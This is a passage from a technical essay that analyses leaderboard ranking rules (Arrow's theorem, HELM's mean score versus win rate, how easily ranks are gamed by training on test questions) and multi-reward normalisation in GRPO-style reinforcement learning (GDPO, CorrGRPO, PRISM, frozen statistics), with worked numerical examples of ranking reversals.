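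Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every combination of rankings, and real metrics may never produce the troublesome ones. *Beyond Arrow* tests three conditions, each of which guarantees that pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking (the first two also require an odd number of metrics):

- **Single-peaked.** The models can be placed along a line so that each metric has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. Of any three models, the middle one is then never last. In a cycle, each of the three is last on some metric.
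- **Group-separable.** Any set of three or more models splits into two groups that no metric mixes. Accuracy might put all the large models above all the small ones, for example, while speed does the opposite. Of any three models, one is then never in the middle, whereas in a cycle each is in the middle on some metric.
- **Near agreement.** Any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

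On questions about human aging, a newer GPT-4 ranks first for accuracy, GPT-3.5 for speed and an older GPT-4 for brevity. The three rankings are still single-peaked because the older GPT-4 is never last. It also beats each of the other models on two of the three metrics.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which each property held when three metrics were used as voters. Each case is one set of models on one subject.

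| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The four accuracy metrics all check, in different ways, whether the answer matches the correct one, so they almost always agree. The conditions hold most reliably when there is little conflict between metrics, which fits Zhang and Hardt's finding about diversity. Also, 60 of the 83 sets compared were random selections of only three to five models. The conditions held less often in larger sets, and leaderboards often list dozens of models.

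Even so, a consistent ranking in 81% of the hardest cases is better than Arrow's theorem might suggest, and majority voting can be useful without a full ranking. If there is a cycle, *Beyond Arrow* recommends checking whether one model beats every other. If none does, it recommends shortlisting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection, only four met any of the three conditions, but 40 gave a consistent ranking. Another 21 had a model that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the full list.

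Under pairwise majority, the comparison between two models doesn't depend on which others are listed, but the winner and the shortlist still can. Without Model 3, Model 1 wins the nine-task example because it beats Model 2. Adding Model 3 creates the cycle and puts all three on the shortlist. If Model 4 is then added, it joins the shortlist because it beats Model 3 by seven tasks to two, even though it loses to Model 2 on every task.

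### Training on the test

A model's rank can depend on which other models are on the leaderboard, and developers can also raise it by training the model on the test questions. For every model on two benchmarks, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in training to put that model first. They assumed that the model would then get a perfect score on those tasks and that its other scores would stay the same. The table shows the number for the median model.

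| Ranking rule | MMLU (22 models, 57 tasks) | BIG-Bench Hard (4,507 models, 24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

By this measure, mean win rate is by far the hardest rule to game. In an invented example, a model scores 45% on each of 24 tasks and beats half the field on each, while the leader averages 74% and beats 95% of the field. Perfect scores on 13 tasks would raise the model's average to 75%, enough to lead on mean score, but would raise its mean win rate only to 77%. It would need perfect scores on 22 tasks to pass the leader's 95%. This is because a perfect score can be far above the leader's score, but a win rate can't exceed 100%, which is only slightly above the leader's.

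The advantage therefore depends on how far the leader's average score is below 100%. If the leader averaged 95%, the model would need 22 tasks under either rule. Mean win rate should offer less extra protection on benchmarks that the best models have almost solved.

The medians also describe typical models, but developers whose models are already near the top are the most likely to gain from cheating. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of models could reach first place with five tasks or fewer under mean score, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. The confidence intervals overlap, so it is unclear which rule best resists cheating by strong contenders.

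Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that mean win rate depends on which models are listed. Mean win rate makes it harder to cheat by training on the tests, but it lets a developer raise its best model's score without cheating, by entering weaker versions of that model. Anyone choosing a rule to prevent gaming should consider both tactics.

### Three formulas, one order

*DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026) reports a leaderboard whose order was the same under three ranking methods. Seven models built interactive data dashboards for 120 tasks, and dashboards made by people were an eighth entrant. A judging model compared the dashboards in pairs. Wang and Deng ranked the entrants with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entrant an ability θ and sets the chance that i beats j to 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). Average win rate gave the same order, as did the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces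 this curve with one based on the normal distribution.

Part of this agreement was close to automatic. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model makes each entrant's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If every pair meets equally often, an entrant with higher ability has more expected wins, so the Bradley–Terry order must match the order of total wins. Wang and Deng came close to this condition, using 3,325 of the 3,360 possible comparisons (28 pairs of the eight entrants on each of 120 tasks).

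For the same reason, the agreement isn't evidence that the ranking would stay the same if the entrants changed. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry gives the same order as Borda and can reverse in the same way. This connection also matters for reward models trained on comparisons. Wang and Deng didn't test adding or removing entrants, but their other checks suggest the order is fairly stable. Giving each topic equal weight swapped only two entrants, whose scores were nearly equal, and using a different judging model left 26 of the 28 pairs in the same order.

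### HELM returns to averages

Stanford CRFM (2025) dropped mean win rate in March 2025, when it launched HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard of 22 models on five tasks. CRFM said it did so because mean win rate depends on which models are being compared and because small changes in scores can reverse ranks. HELM Capabilities ranks models by mean score instead. Four of its tasks already had scores between 0 and 1. CRFM rescales the fifth, WildBench, from its fixed range of 1 to 10, so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1.

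HELM Long Context (September 2025) and HELM Arabic (December 2025) also report mean scores. HELM has been in maintenance mode since June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

The published HELM Long Context scores show the effect of the rule change. The leaderboard lists 11 models on five tasks, so each model can have up to 50 wins. The table counts a tie as half a win and shows the top five models.

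| Model | Mean score | Wins out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 35 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 33.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 36 |

GPT-4.1 comes first under both rules, but GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick swap second and fifth place. Both of CRFM's objections apply to the count of wins. Maverick leads Gemini 2.0 Flash by 36 wins to 35. Removing Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which is seventh by mean score, would tie them at 31. Adding a copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash that was very slightly worse on every task would put the original ahead of Maverick by 40 to 39. Neither change would affect the other models' mean scores.

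Small differences also get too much weight. On summarising novels, Maverick scores 0.161 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.160. With only 100 test items per task, this difference is almost certainly noise, but Maverick gets a full win for it. GPT-4.1 mini gets the same credit for leading 0.64 to 0.55 on HotPotQA, a question-answering task.

HELM originally adopted win rates to avoid a problem with mean scores, which is that tests with a wider spread of scores have more influence on the average. The summarisation scores run only from 0.110 to 0.176, while those for HotPotQA run from 0.35 to 0.70. The difference between the best and worst summariser therefore affects the average less than a fifth as much as the difference between the best and worst model on HotPotQA. Llama 4 Scout is the best summariser of the 11 models and still comes eighth overall. Ranking by mean score removes the dependence on which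 models are listed, but the ranking now depends on treating a point of summarisation as equal to a point of question answering. Nothing in CRFM's account suggests that anyone decided the two were worth the same.

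## Training a language model on several rewards at once

During training, many developers score a language model's answers to the same prompt against one another, as HELM once did with whole models. Here the options are the answers, and the objectives are rewards, such as one for a correct result and one for brevity. The comparison matters more than it does on a leaderboard because it determines what the model learns.

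### One divisor for the whole group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares answers to one prompt at a time. The model samples several answers, which form a *rollout group*, and each answer earns a reward. GRPO converts the reward into an *advantage*, the number that sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages that answer. With several rewards, developers usually multiply each by its weight and add them up to get a total R. Then

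advantage = (R − mean of R in the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group).

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. The group's rewards serve as the benchmark, so developers don't need a second model to predict the expected reward for each prompt.

GRPO subtracts the same mean from the total of every answer in the group and divides by the same number, so the advantages rank the answers in the same order as the totals. The divisor affects only the size of the advantages. In a group of two answers, for example, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2.

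Rescaling alone can still change what a model learns. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for diversity. With such a bonus, dividing by the standard deviation changed by up to 0.19 the probabilities at which training was predicted to settle. Models with 9 billion parameters, trained to test the prediction, settled within 0.01 of the predicted probabilities.

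### A divisor for each reward

In January 2026 Liu and colleagues, at NVIDIA, proposed GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), the method whose response to different weights came up earlier. It normalises each reward within the group before adding:

sum = w₁(r₁ − mean₁)/sd₁ + w₂(r₂ − mean₂)/sd₂ + …

Here mean₁ and sd₁ are the group's mean and standard deviation on the first reward. The formula is the z-score total from the first section, with the rollout group as the option set. So each reward's effective weight, w/sd, depends on the other answers the model sampled.

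GDPO then normalises once more, over all the answers to all the prompts in a training batch:

advantage = (sum − mean of the sums in the batch) / (standard deviation of the sums in the batch).

This step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards, and training occasionally failed to converge without it. Like GRPO's normalisation, it preserves the order of the answers, so it can't undo a reversal. It also can't change an advantage from positive to negative, because the sums in each group already average zero.

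With only one reward, GDPO cannot reverse rankings. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that GDPO's advantages then equal GRPO's multiplied by √(B/M), where B is the number of groups in the batch and M is the number of groups in which the reward varies.

### The same two answers in two groups

Suppose an answer either earns a reward or doesn't, and the weights are 1.1 on the first reward and 1 on the second. Answer A earns only the first reward, written (1, 0), for a raw total of 1.1. Answer B earns only the second, (0, 1), for a raw total of 1. The model samples two more answers, and the table shows two possibilities for them. The GDPO figures are the sums before the batch step.

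| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Other two answers | (0, 1) and (0, 0) | (1, 0) and (0, 0) |
| Standard deviation of the first reward | 0.433 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the second reward | 0.5 | 0.433 |
| GDPO sum for A | 0.905 | 0.523 |
| GDPO sum for B | 0.365 | 0.632 |
| Leader under GDPO | A by 0.54 | B by 0.11 |
| Leader under GRPO | A by 0.22 | A by 0.22 |

The weighted raw reward favours A both times, but GDPO favours B in the second group. By the first section's condition, A leads when the second reward's standard deviation is more than 1/1.1, or 0.91, times the first's. The ratio is 1.15 in the first group and 0.87 in the second. (These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version, which Liu and colleagues use in their illustrations, gives leads of 0.47 and 0.09 with the same reversal.)

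Both answers have positive sums in both groups, so training reinforces both, and the reversal changes only which one it reinforces more. A reversal can also flip the signs of these sums. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) normalises rewards separately to train a diffusion language model, which can fill in several tokens at once. In mathematics, a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. Each answer also earns the average number of tokens the model produced each time it ran. The paper describes the method as preserving the ranking within a group. This is true of each reward alone, but not of the total, as four invented answers show.

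| Answer | Correct | Tokens per run | Raw total | GRPO advantage | GDPO sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 3 | 4 | 0.63 | −0.41 |
| B | no | 4 | 3 | −0.63 | 0.41 |
| C | yes | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1.26 | 1 |
| D | no | 3.5 | 2.5 | −1.26 | −1 |

GRPO reinforces the correct answer A and discourages the wrong answer B. GDPO does the opposite, because the four speeds are close together and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the differences. *LightningRL* guards against this with an extra training term that makes correct answers more likely whatever their speed. Without that term, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 90.3% to 80.7%.

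### How the trade-off moves during training

If a reward is either 1 or 0, its standard deviation within a group of answers depends only on the share p that score 1, and equals √(p(1 − p)).

| Answers earning the reward | 1 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.242 | 0.433 | 0.5 | 0.433 | 0.242 |
| Effective weight, if the stated weight is 1 | 4.13 | 2.31 | 2 | 2.31 | 4.13 |

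When at most half the answers earn each reward, the reward that fewer answers earn gets more effective weight. B therefore overtakes A in the second group, where only B earns the second reward. Once more than half the answers earn a reward, its effective weight rises again as failures become rarer. A reward has no effect on the comparison if every answer earns it or none does.

The trade-off therefore differs between prompts, because the share of correct answers is higher on easy prompts than on hard ones. It also shifts as the model improves. *SAW* (2026) reports that when GRPO was used to train a model to call software tools, the correctness reward soon levelled off while the format reward kept changing. Under GDPO, changes like these would alter the effective weights even if the developers did not change the stated weights.

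The effect can be large late in training. Suppose a developer weights correctness and brevity equally, and the model gives 16 answers to a prompt. Eight are correct, and all but one are short. The long answer is correct. Its raw total is 1, the same as for a short wrong answer, so GRPO gives both an advantage of −0.88. GDPO gives the long correct answer −2.87 and each short wrong answer −0.74, so it discourages the long answer almost four times as strongly despite the equal weights.

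Developers can rule out some reversals by setting the weights far enough apart. With two all-or-nothing rewards and an even number G of answers, one standard deviation can be at most G/(2√(G − 1)) times the other. That is 1.15 for four answers, 2.07 for 16 and 2.87 for 32. If the ratio between the stated weights exceeds this limit, GDPO can't rank an answer that earns only the less important reward above one that earns only the more important. But the developer then can't express a mild preference between the rewards. Rewards that take a range of values, like the speeds above, have no such limit, because their standard deviation can be arbitrarily small when the answers' values are close together.

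### Why developers normalise separately

Normalising each reward separately avoids having to set weights for scores with no common unit. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on two rewards. One measures faithfulness to the prompt, as the share of yes-or-no questions about the prompt that the image satisfies. The other measures how good the image looks, using PickScore, a model trained on people's choices between images. They found the weights in a raw sum extremely hard to tune, because the reward that varies most within the group dominates. With GDPO, the faithfulness score rose by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Training on either reward alone lowered the other.

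Liu and colleagues argue mainly that GRPO discards information. For example, when two answers are scored on two all-or-nothing rewards and one earns neither, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earned one reward or both. GDPO gives it twice as much for earning both. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also fix this case, but Liu and colleagues calculate that in larger groups of answers, this change leaves far more reward combinations indistinguishable than GDPO does.

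Liu and colleagues also give an example with three answers, two of which earn only the first reward while the last earns only the second. At equal weights, GDPO gives all three answers zero advantage, as GRPO does, because the two normalised rewards cancel exactly, although Liu and colleagues write that the advantages would be non-zero. With three answers, any two all-or-nothing rewards that vary across the answers have the same standard deviation, so GDPO can separate (1, 0) from (0, 1) at equal weights only in groups of four or more.

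In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) make the argument for continuous rewards. They trained models at Apple to describe images, with rewards for accurate claims, for covering the content of a reference caption and for good writing. They prove that under GRPO, an answer's advantage depends only on its total reward once the other answers are fixed. A fluent but incomplete caption therefore gets the same advantage as a complete but clumsy one if their totals match. Normalising each reward separately can give them different advantages.

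It can do so only by changing the trade-off, though. If the weights express what the developer wants, two answers with equal totals are equally good and should be treated the same. Separating such ties also makes reversals unavoidable. In the second group above, equal weights would tie A and B on raw reward, while GDPO would put B ahead by 0.31. Raising the first weight slightly makes A better on raw reward, but B stays ahead under GDPO until the weight reaches 1.155. The extra information is useful when the developer has no confidence in the weights, but GDPO then sets the trade-off by how much the answers in the group happen to vary, not by a judgement about their value.

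### What GDPO's results show

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool calling, mathematics and programming. The table gives some of the results. In tool calling, the model had to choose the right software function and follow a required format. In programming, the pass rate is the share of test cases the model's code passed.

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
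| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Average accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| CodeContests, two rewards, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Pass rate | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| | Too long | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| CodeContests, three rewards, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Pass rate | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| | Too long | 19.3% | 15.8% |
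| | Crashed or failed to compile | 3.9% | 2.5% |

The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs. A larger model, Qwen2.5-3B, gained less, with accuracy rising from 39.2% to 40.9% and correct format from 81.6% to 82.2%. In mathematics, three models were tested on five benchmarks each. GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons, but its accuracy was higher in only ten, equal in one and lower in four. GDPO gives rare violations a larger effective weight, which may help explain why its advantage was more consistent on length. Training the smallest model with GRPO also became unstable, and correctness began to fall after about 400 steps, while it kept rising with GDPO.

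These are good results, but they provide little evidence about reversals, because some of the tasks hardly allow them. The two-reward programming task allows none, because the model earned the brevity reward only if its code passed every test. Any program that earned the brevity reward therefore matched or beat every other program on both rewards, which left no trade-off to reverse. GDPO still raised the pass rate on all four programming benchmarks in this set-up, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points, so these gains came from changing the sizes of the advantages.

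In the main mathematics experiment, both rewards were all-or-nothing and equally weighted, so a long correct answer and a short wrong one had equal totals. GDPO could rank either one higher, depending on the rest of the group, but it could never rank an answer above one with a higher raw total. It could do that in tool calling, where correctness ranged from −3 to 3, and in the three-reward programming task, where one program might pass more tests and another might avoid crashing. Liu and colleagues report the final scores for these tasks but not how often the order of two answers changed.

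The same applies to the other comparisons. When Ye and colleagues replaced GDPO with GRPO at equal weights, their model's score for correct and complete captions fell from 52.0 to 38.0, below the 43.3 it had before training. Its captions also became less than half as long. This shows that an equally weighted raw sum was a bad objective for that task, but not that the task needed separate normalisation, because they didn't try GRPO with other weights. There is evidence of that need in mathematics, where GRPO didn't match GDPO's best combination of accuracy and brevity on AIME at any of the weights in Liu and colleagues' earlier experiment.

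*LightningRL* comes closest to measuring what happens within groups. It reports a "collapse ratio", the share of pairs of answers whose advantages are almost equal, and finds that separate normalisation lowers it substantially. Accuracy on GSM8K was 90.3% with separate normalisation and 85.3% without. But the ratio ignores which answer in a pair has the higher advantage, so a reversal would count as an improvement. Counting reversals would take little extra work, since the training software already computes every reward for every answer and could compare the two orders.

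### Keeping the order of the raw total

Alibaba's *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (September 2026), a paper about a model that plans tasks on mobile phones, objects to GDPO because dividing each reward by its own standard deviation changes the effective weights and "can alter trajectory rankings under the composed reward". (A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task.) Its alternative keeps a single divisor for the group but prevents it from becoming too small.

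The Alibaba team's method also addresses a fault in GRPO. Suppose an attempt earns 1 for success, minus 0.1 times a measure of its cost. If every attempt succeeds, only the costs vary, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels the 0.1. Training then pushes as hard for small reductions in cost on tasks the model has mastered as it does for success on other tasks. The team keeps the divisor from falling below √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate above which the cost penalty applies. If p were 0.8, the minimum would be 0.4. If the costs had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the advantages would then fall from 1 to 0.1 × 0.2/0.4, or 0.05.

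In an ablation on a model with 27 billion parameters, the full method matched ordinary reinforcement learning on accuracy while using 32.5% fewer output tokens. Removing the minimum made answers even shorter but clearly lowered accuracy. The minimum never changes the order of two attempts in a group, so this result is evidence about the size of the advantages. The ablation didn't include GDPO, so it doesn't show how harmful the reversals in the team's objection are.

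The team's method also depends on the option set. It rewards partial progress when few attempts in the group succeed, success alone when the success rate is moderate, and low cost when most succeed. Suppose two attempts fail, and the one that got further also cost more. That attempt ranks above the other in a group where most attempts fail, but below it in a group where most succeed. The shared divisor doesn't remove this reversal, because the reward itself differs between the groups. But the developers chose this dependence and can state the rule, whereas GDPO changes the weights as a side effect.

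*PersonalPlan* (2026) normalises its three rewards for teaching-plan quality within each group, but leaves its most important objective, a penalty for invalid plans, unscaled so that the penalty keeps its size. The penalty therefore always outweighs the same number of standard deviations of quality, but how many points that represents still depends on the group. GRPO then normalises the total, so a penalty that every plan in the group incurs equally cancels out.

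### CorrGRPO

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, also keep the raw total and change only the shared divisor. They start from the fact that the variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. A reward with a large scale can dominate that sum. In their example with three rewards, the variance of one accounts for 91% of it. They replace each covariance with a correlation, which doesn't depend on scale:

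advantage = (R − mean of R in the group) / √(sum of all correlations between the rewards)

The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1, so for two rewards the divisor is √(2 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between them. The actual formula adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. In both example groups, ρ is −0.58 and the divisor is 0.92, so A leads B by 0.11 in both. An appendix to the paper proves that CorrGRPO's advantages always equal GRPO's multiplied by a single positive number for the whole group.

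They tested it on programming with seven rewards, whose weights ranged from 0.05 for correct formatting to 0.60 for passing every test. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks.

| Size of Qwen2.5-Coder | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 23.84 | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.48 | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
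| 3 billion | 41.93 | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7 billion | 47.64 | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

CorrGRPO has the highest average at every model size, and GDPO clearly beats GRPO only at the largest. On the 228 test problems from the benchmark used for training, the largest CorrGRPO model solved 55, against 37 for GDPO and 36 for GRPO, while the smallest solved 9, against 8 for GDPO and 7 for GRPO. The largest CorrGRPO model's programs were correct more often than GRPO's but ran without errors less often (80.7% against 85.5%).

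CorrGRPO also beat GRPO on average in tool calling with three models. In a test of agents that must complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions, it raised a combined score for usefulness and security from 31.4% to 47.9% for one model, but only from 57.4% to 58.6% for another. Neither experiment included GDPO.

GRPO and the method compared with it order the answers in a group identically, yet their results differ by up to 4.2 percentage points in programming. Changing the size of the advantages is therefore enough to produce differences as large as most of those between GRPO and GDPO. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, GRPO without division by the standard deviation also kept the raw order, but models trained that way produced the correct format 0% of the time, against 76.3% with the division. GDPO changes both the sizes and, on some prompts, the order, so a difference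 in final scores can't show whether the reversals helped or hurt. A cleaner test would keep the sizes similar and change only the order.

CorrGRPO also has drawbacks. Its divisor doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward doubles its advantages, while GRPO's stay the same. The divisor can also become tiny. If some answers in a group are correct but long and the rest are short but wrong, the two rewards are perfectly opposed and their correlations add up to zero. This leaves only the tiny constant in the divisor, so the advantages become enormous unless the weights are equal.

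Keeping the raw order also makes sense only if the raw total is meaningful. It is in the programming experiment, where each reward has a known range and the researchers chose the weights. When scores have no common unit, as in *Arena-T2I Hard*, the raw order may be as arbitrary as GDPO's, but it at least stays the same from one group to the next.

### Combining policies instead of rewards

Another approach is to avoid adding the rewards together during most of the training. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes PRISM, which trains a separate policy, or way of choosing the next token, for each reward. The policies share one language model, but each has its own learned prefix. PRISM also trains a negative policy to produce answers that fail on any of the rewards. To write an answer, PRISM computes a weighted sum of the per-reward policies' scores for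 each possible next token, using adjustable weights, and subtracts a multiple of the negative policy's score.

Users can therefore change the balance without retraining. In a tool-calling test with three positive policies, Liang and colleagues gave one policy a weight of 0.55 and the others 0.25 each. Emphasising correctness gave the highest accuracy, and emphasising format gave the highest share of correctly formatted answers. However, memory and computation grow with the number of policies, because the model must run once per policy at every token, though these runs can be parallel.

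On science questions, PRISM raised the overall score of DeepSeek-R1-1.5B to 62.7, against 45.0 for GDPO and 41.4 for GRPO. Much of the gain came from better formatting. On GPQA, the harder of the two benchmarks, 81% of PRISM's answers followed the required format, against 26% of GDPO's, while accuracy was 33.0% against 28.3%. The published lead for a second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is 71.3 to 63.3, but PRISM's GPQA average doesn't match the figures being averaged. Calculating it as for the other methods gives PRISM an overall score of 65.9. With a third model, PRISM led GRPO by only 69.3 to 68.7. On helpfulness and safety, PRISM scored slightly higher than both GDPO and GRPO, which were almost level.

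In theory, PRISM's weights apply to the raw rewards, so the trade-off between them would stay fixed whatever other answers the model sampled. In practice, each positive policy learns from advantages normalised within the group. Normalising can't reverse the order of two answers on the policy's single reward, but the weights no longer correspond to reward points, so a user can't tell from a weight of 0.55 how much correctness the model will give up for better formatting. The negative policy combines the rewards within each group, so it can reverse the order of two answers. Its formula ranks A below B in the first example group and above B in the second.

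## Normalising against a fixed reference

When training normalises each reward within a rollout group, the trade-off between rewards depends partly on which other answers were sampled. Developers can avoid this by fixing each reward's scale before training starts. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with Quark, Alibaba's model for answering medical questions.

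### Statistics from the starting model

Some of Quark's rewards depended on whether an answer met a rule, such as citing a source in the right format, while others were open-ended scores from reward models. In a raw sum, the rewards with the largest numbers would dominate. Normalising each reward by its mean and standard deviation over the current answers would prevent that, but these values shift quickly early in training, which according to Xu and colleagues makes training oscillate.

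They therefore measure the statistics only once. Before reinforcement learning begins, the starting model answers a set of validation prompts, and they record each reward's mean μ and standard deviation σ. For the rest of training,

normalised reward = (raw reward − μ) / σ, clipped to lie between −δ and δ,

where δ might be 5. The weighted total then goes to GRPO, which keeps the order of the answers in each group.

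In the last section's example, answer A earns only the first reward, with a weight of 1.1, and answer B earns only the second, with a weight of 1. Normalising within the group put A ahead in one group and B ahead in the other. Freezing the standard deviations gives the same order in every group, but which order depends on the starting model's answers. If both frozen standard deviations are 0.5, A leads by 0.2. If they are 0.5 for the first reward and 0.433 for the second, B leads by 0.11.

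The frozen σ also includes variation between prompts, but GRPO compares answers only within a group that shares a prompt. Suppose one reward has a σ of 5, mostly because some prompts are easier than others, and its scores for the same prompt have a standard deviation of only 1. Another reward has a σ of 1, all from differences between answers to the same prompt. After normalising, the first reward varies only a fifth as much within a group as the second, so at equal weights it has much less influence on training.

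### What Quark's results show

Xu and colleagues didn't test frozen statistics against any other normalisation. They report that a version using their normalisation scheme scored 0.830 for honesty and 0.225 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.770 and 0.165 for a baseline, and gave answers that were 35% longer. But the baseline had only supervised fine-tuning, so the gains could come from reinforcement learning in general.

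Their other experiments compare ways of setting the weights. One scheme adjusts the weights until every reward contributes the same share of the total. It oscillated, and the model's use of image search collapsed between steps 200 and 400. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the scheme raising the weights of difficult rewards before the model could learn from them. Frozen normalisation may have contributed, because it makes each reward average about zero at the start, and shares of a total near zero are unstable.

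The paper's preferred scheme multiplies each reward's base weight by three factors. The first rises when the model is far below its target on that reward, and the second rises when average confidence in its answers is low. The third falls when the reward overlaps with others. Senior physicians compared the two schemes' answers to 100 hard questions without knowing which scheme had produced which answer. They preferred the three-factor scheme 32 times and the equal-share scheme 15 times, and they found 9 severe errors in the three-factor scheme's answers and 21 in the equal-share scheme's. Removing the first factor made the honesty score fall during training instead of rising.

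These results support the three-factor weights over equal shares, but those weights bring back the dependence that freezing removed, because all three factors are computed from the current batch of answers. The overlap factor, for example, is 1/(1 + the sum of the reward's absolute correlations with the others). Suppose rewards 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.2, and reward 3 is uncorrelated with both. Reward 1's factor is then 0.83 and reward 3's is 1. If an answer leads another by 1 on reward 1 and trails by 0.7 on reward 3, it wins by 0.83 to 0.7, other things being equal. In a batch where the correlation is 0.8, reward 1's factor is 0.56, and the same answer loses by 0.56 to 0.7.

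The developers chose this dependence to focus training on the model's weaknesses, and they can log the weights at each step. But Quark's trade-offs can change even though its scales are fixed.

### Why fixed bounds preserve the order

Fixing both the scales and the weights rules out reversals under any scoring rule that looks at one option at a time. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Choose a lower bound L and an upper bound U for each objective without using the option set.
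2. An option's normalised score, (x − L)/(U − L), then depends only on its own raw score x.
3. Combine these scores by any fixed rule with fixed weights. Each option's total depends only on that option.
4. Adding or deleting other options therefore changes neither total(A) nor total(B), so the sign of total(A) − total(B) stays the same.

The combining rule can be a sum, a product or something more complicated, and can include clipping. Frozen means and standard deviations work the same way as bounds. A method that meets these conditions also passes all three of Wang and Triantaphyllou's tests, because each option keeps its total when the software alters another option or compares the options in pairs. The proof fails if the method takes anything else from the option set, such as TOPSIS's best and worst points.

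Edalatpanah proves this in Proposition 7 for PEJWAK, the nonlinear scoring rule tested on eight invented suppliers in the first section. PEJWAK moves each normalised score towards the supplier's own weighted average before adding the scores, so no supplier's score depends on another's once the bounds are fixed. All the reversals in that test came from recalculating the bounds.

The eight deletions and one addition produced nine reversals in total. The size of a change in bounds was a poor predictor of how many pairs it reversed. Deleting supplier 3 shrank one range by 21% and reversed no pairs, while deleting supplier 4 shrank two ranges by only 8% and 6% and reversed two pairs.

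One of those pairs was suppliers 8 and 6. Supplier 8 had the second-worst score on the fourth criterion, so deleting supplier 4 made it the worst, and its normalised score fell from 0.056 to 0. In a weighted sum, this would lower its total by 0.008. But PEJWAK multiplies powers of the score and the average, so a zero score makes the whole term zero. That term had been 0.061, which is more than supplier 8's lead of 0.056 over supplier 6.

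Deleting supplier 5 reverses the order of some pairs under both PEJWAK and a plain weighted sum. The deletion raises the minimum on the fifth criterion from 22 to 56, which is supplier 1's score, so supplier 1's normalised score on that criterion drops from 0.459 to 0. Supplier 1 then falls behind suppliers 7 and 8 under PEJWAK, and behind suppliers 3 and 7 under the weighted sum.

Fixed bounds would prevent all nine reversals, but a buyer would still have to choose the bounds. With the original eight suppliers' ranges, supplier 3 ranks second. With ranges wide enough to include the added ninth supplier, supplier 3 drops to fourth, behind suppliers 5 and 1. Later additions or deletions would not reverse either ranking, and the proposition gives no reason to prefer one.

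### The four answers on fixed scales

The four answers from the first section show how much this choice matters. Suppose helpfulness ranges from 0 to 10, safety ranges from 0 to 100, and each has a weight of 0.5.

| Answer | Raw scores | Normalised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 60) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.70 |
| B | (5, 80) | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.65 |
| C | (0, 70) | (0, 0.7) | 0.35 |
| D | (6, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.30 |

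With fixed bounds, A leads B by 0.05 whether or not C and D are in the set. When min-max used the observed ranges, B led before D was added, so fixing the bounds has changed the original winner. The fixed bounds make one point of helpfulness equal to ten points of safety, which happens to be the same trade-off that adding D produced.

If the developer instead sets the safety scale at 50 to 100, perhaps because no acceptable answer scores below 50, one point of helpfulness equals five of safety. B then leads 0.55 to 0.50. A leads only if the bottom of the safety scale is below 33.3. Adding or removing other answers no longer affects whether A or B leads, but the developer can change the winner by moving a bound that may look like a technical detail.

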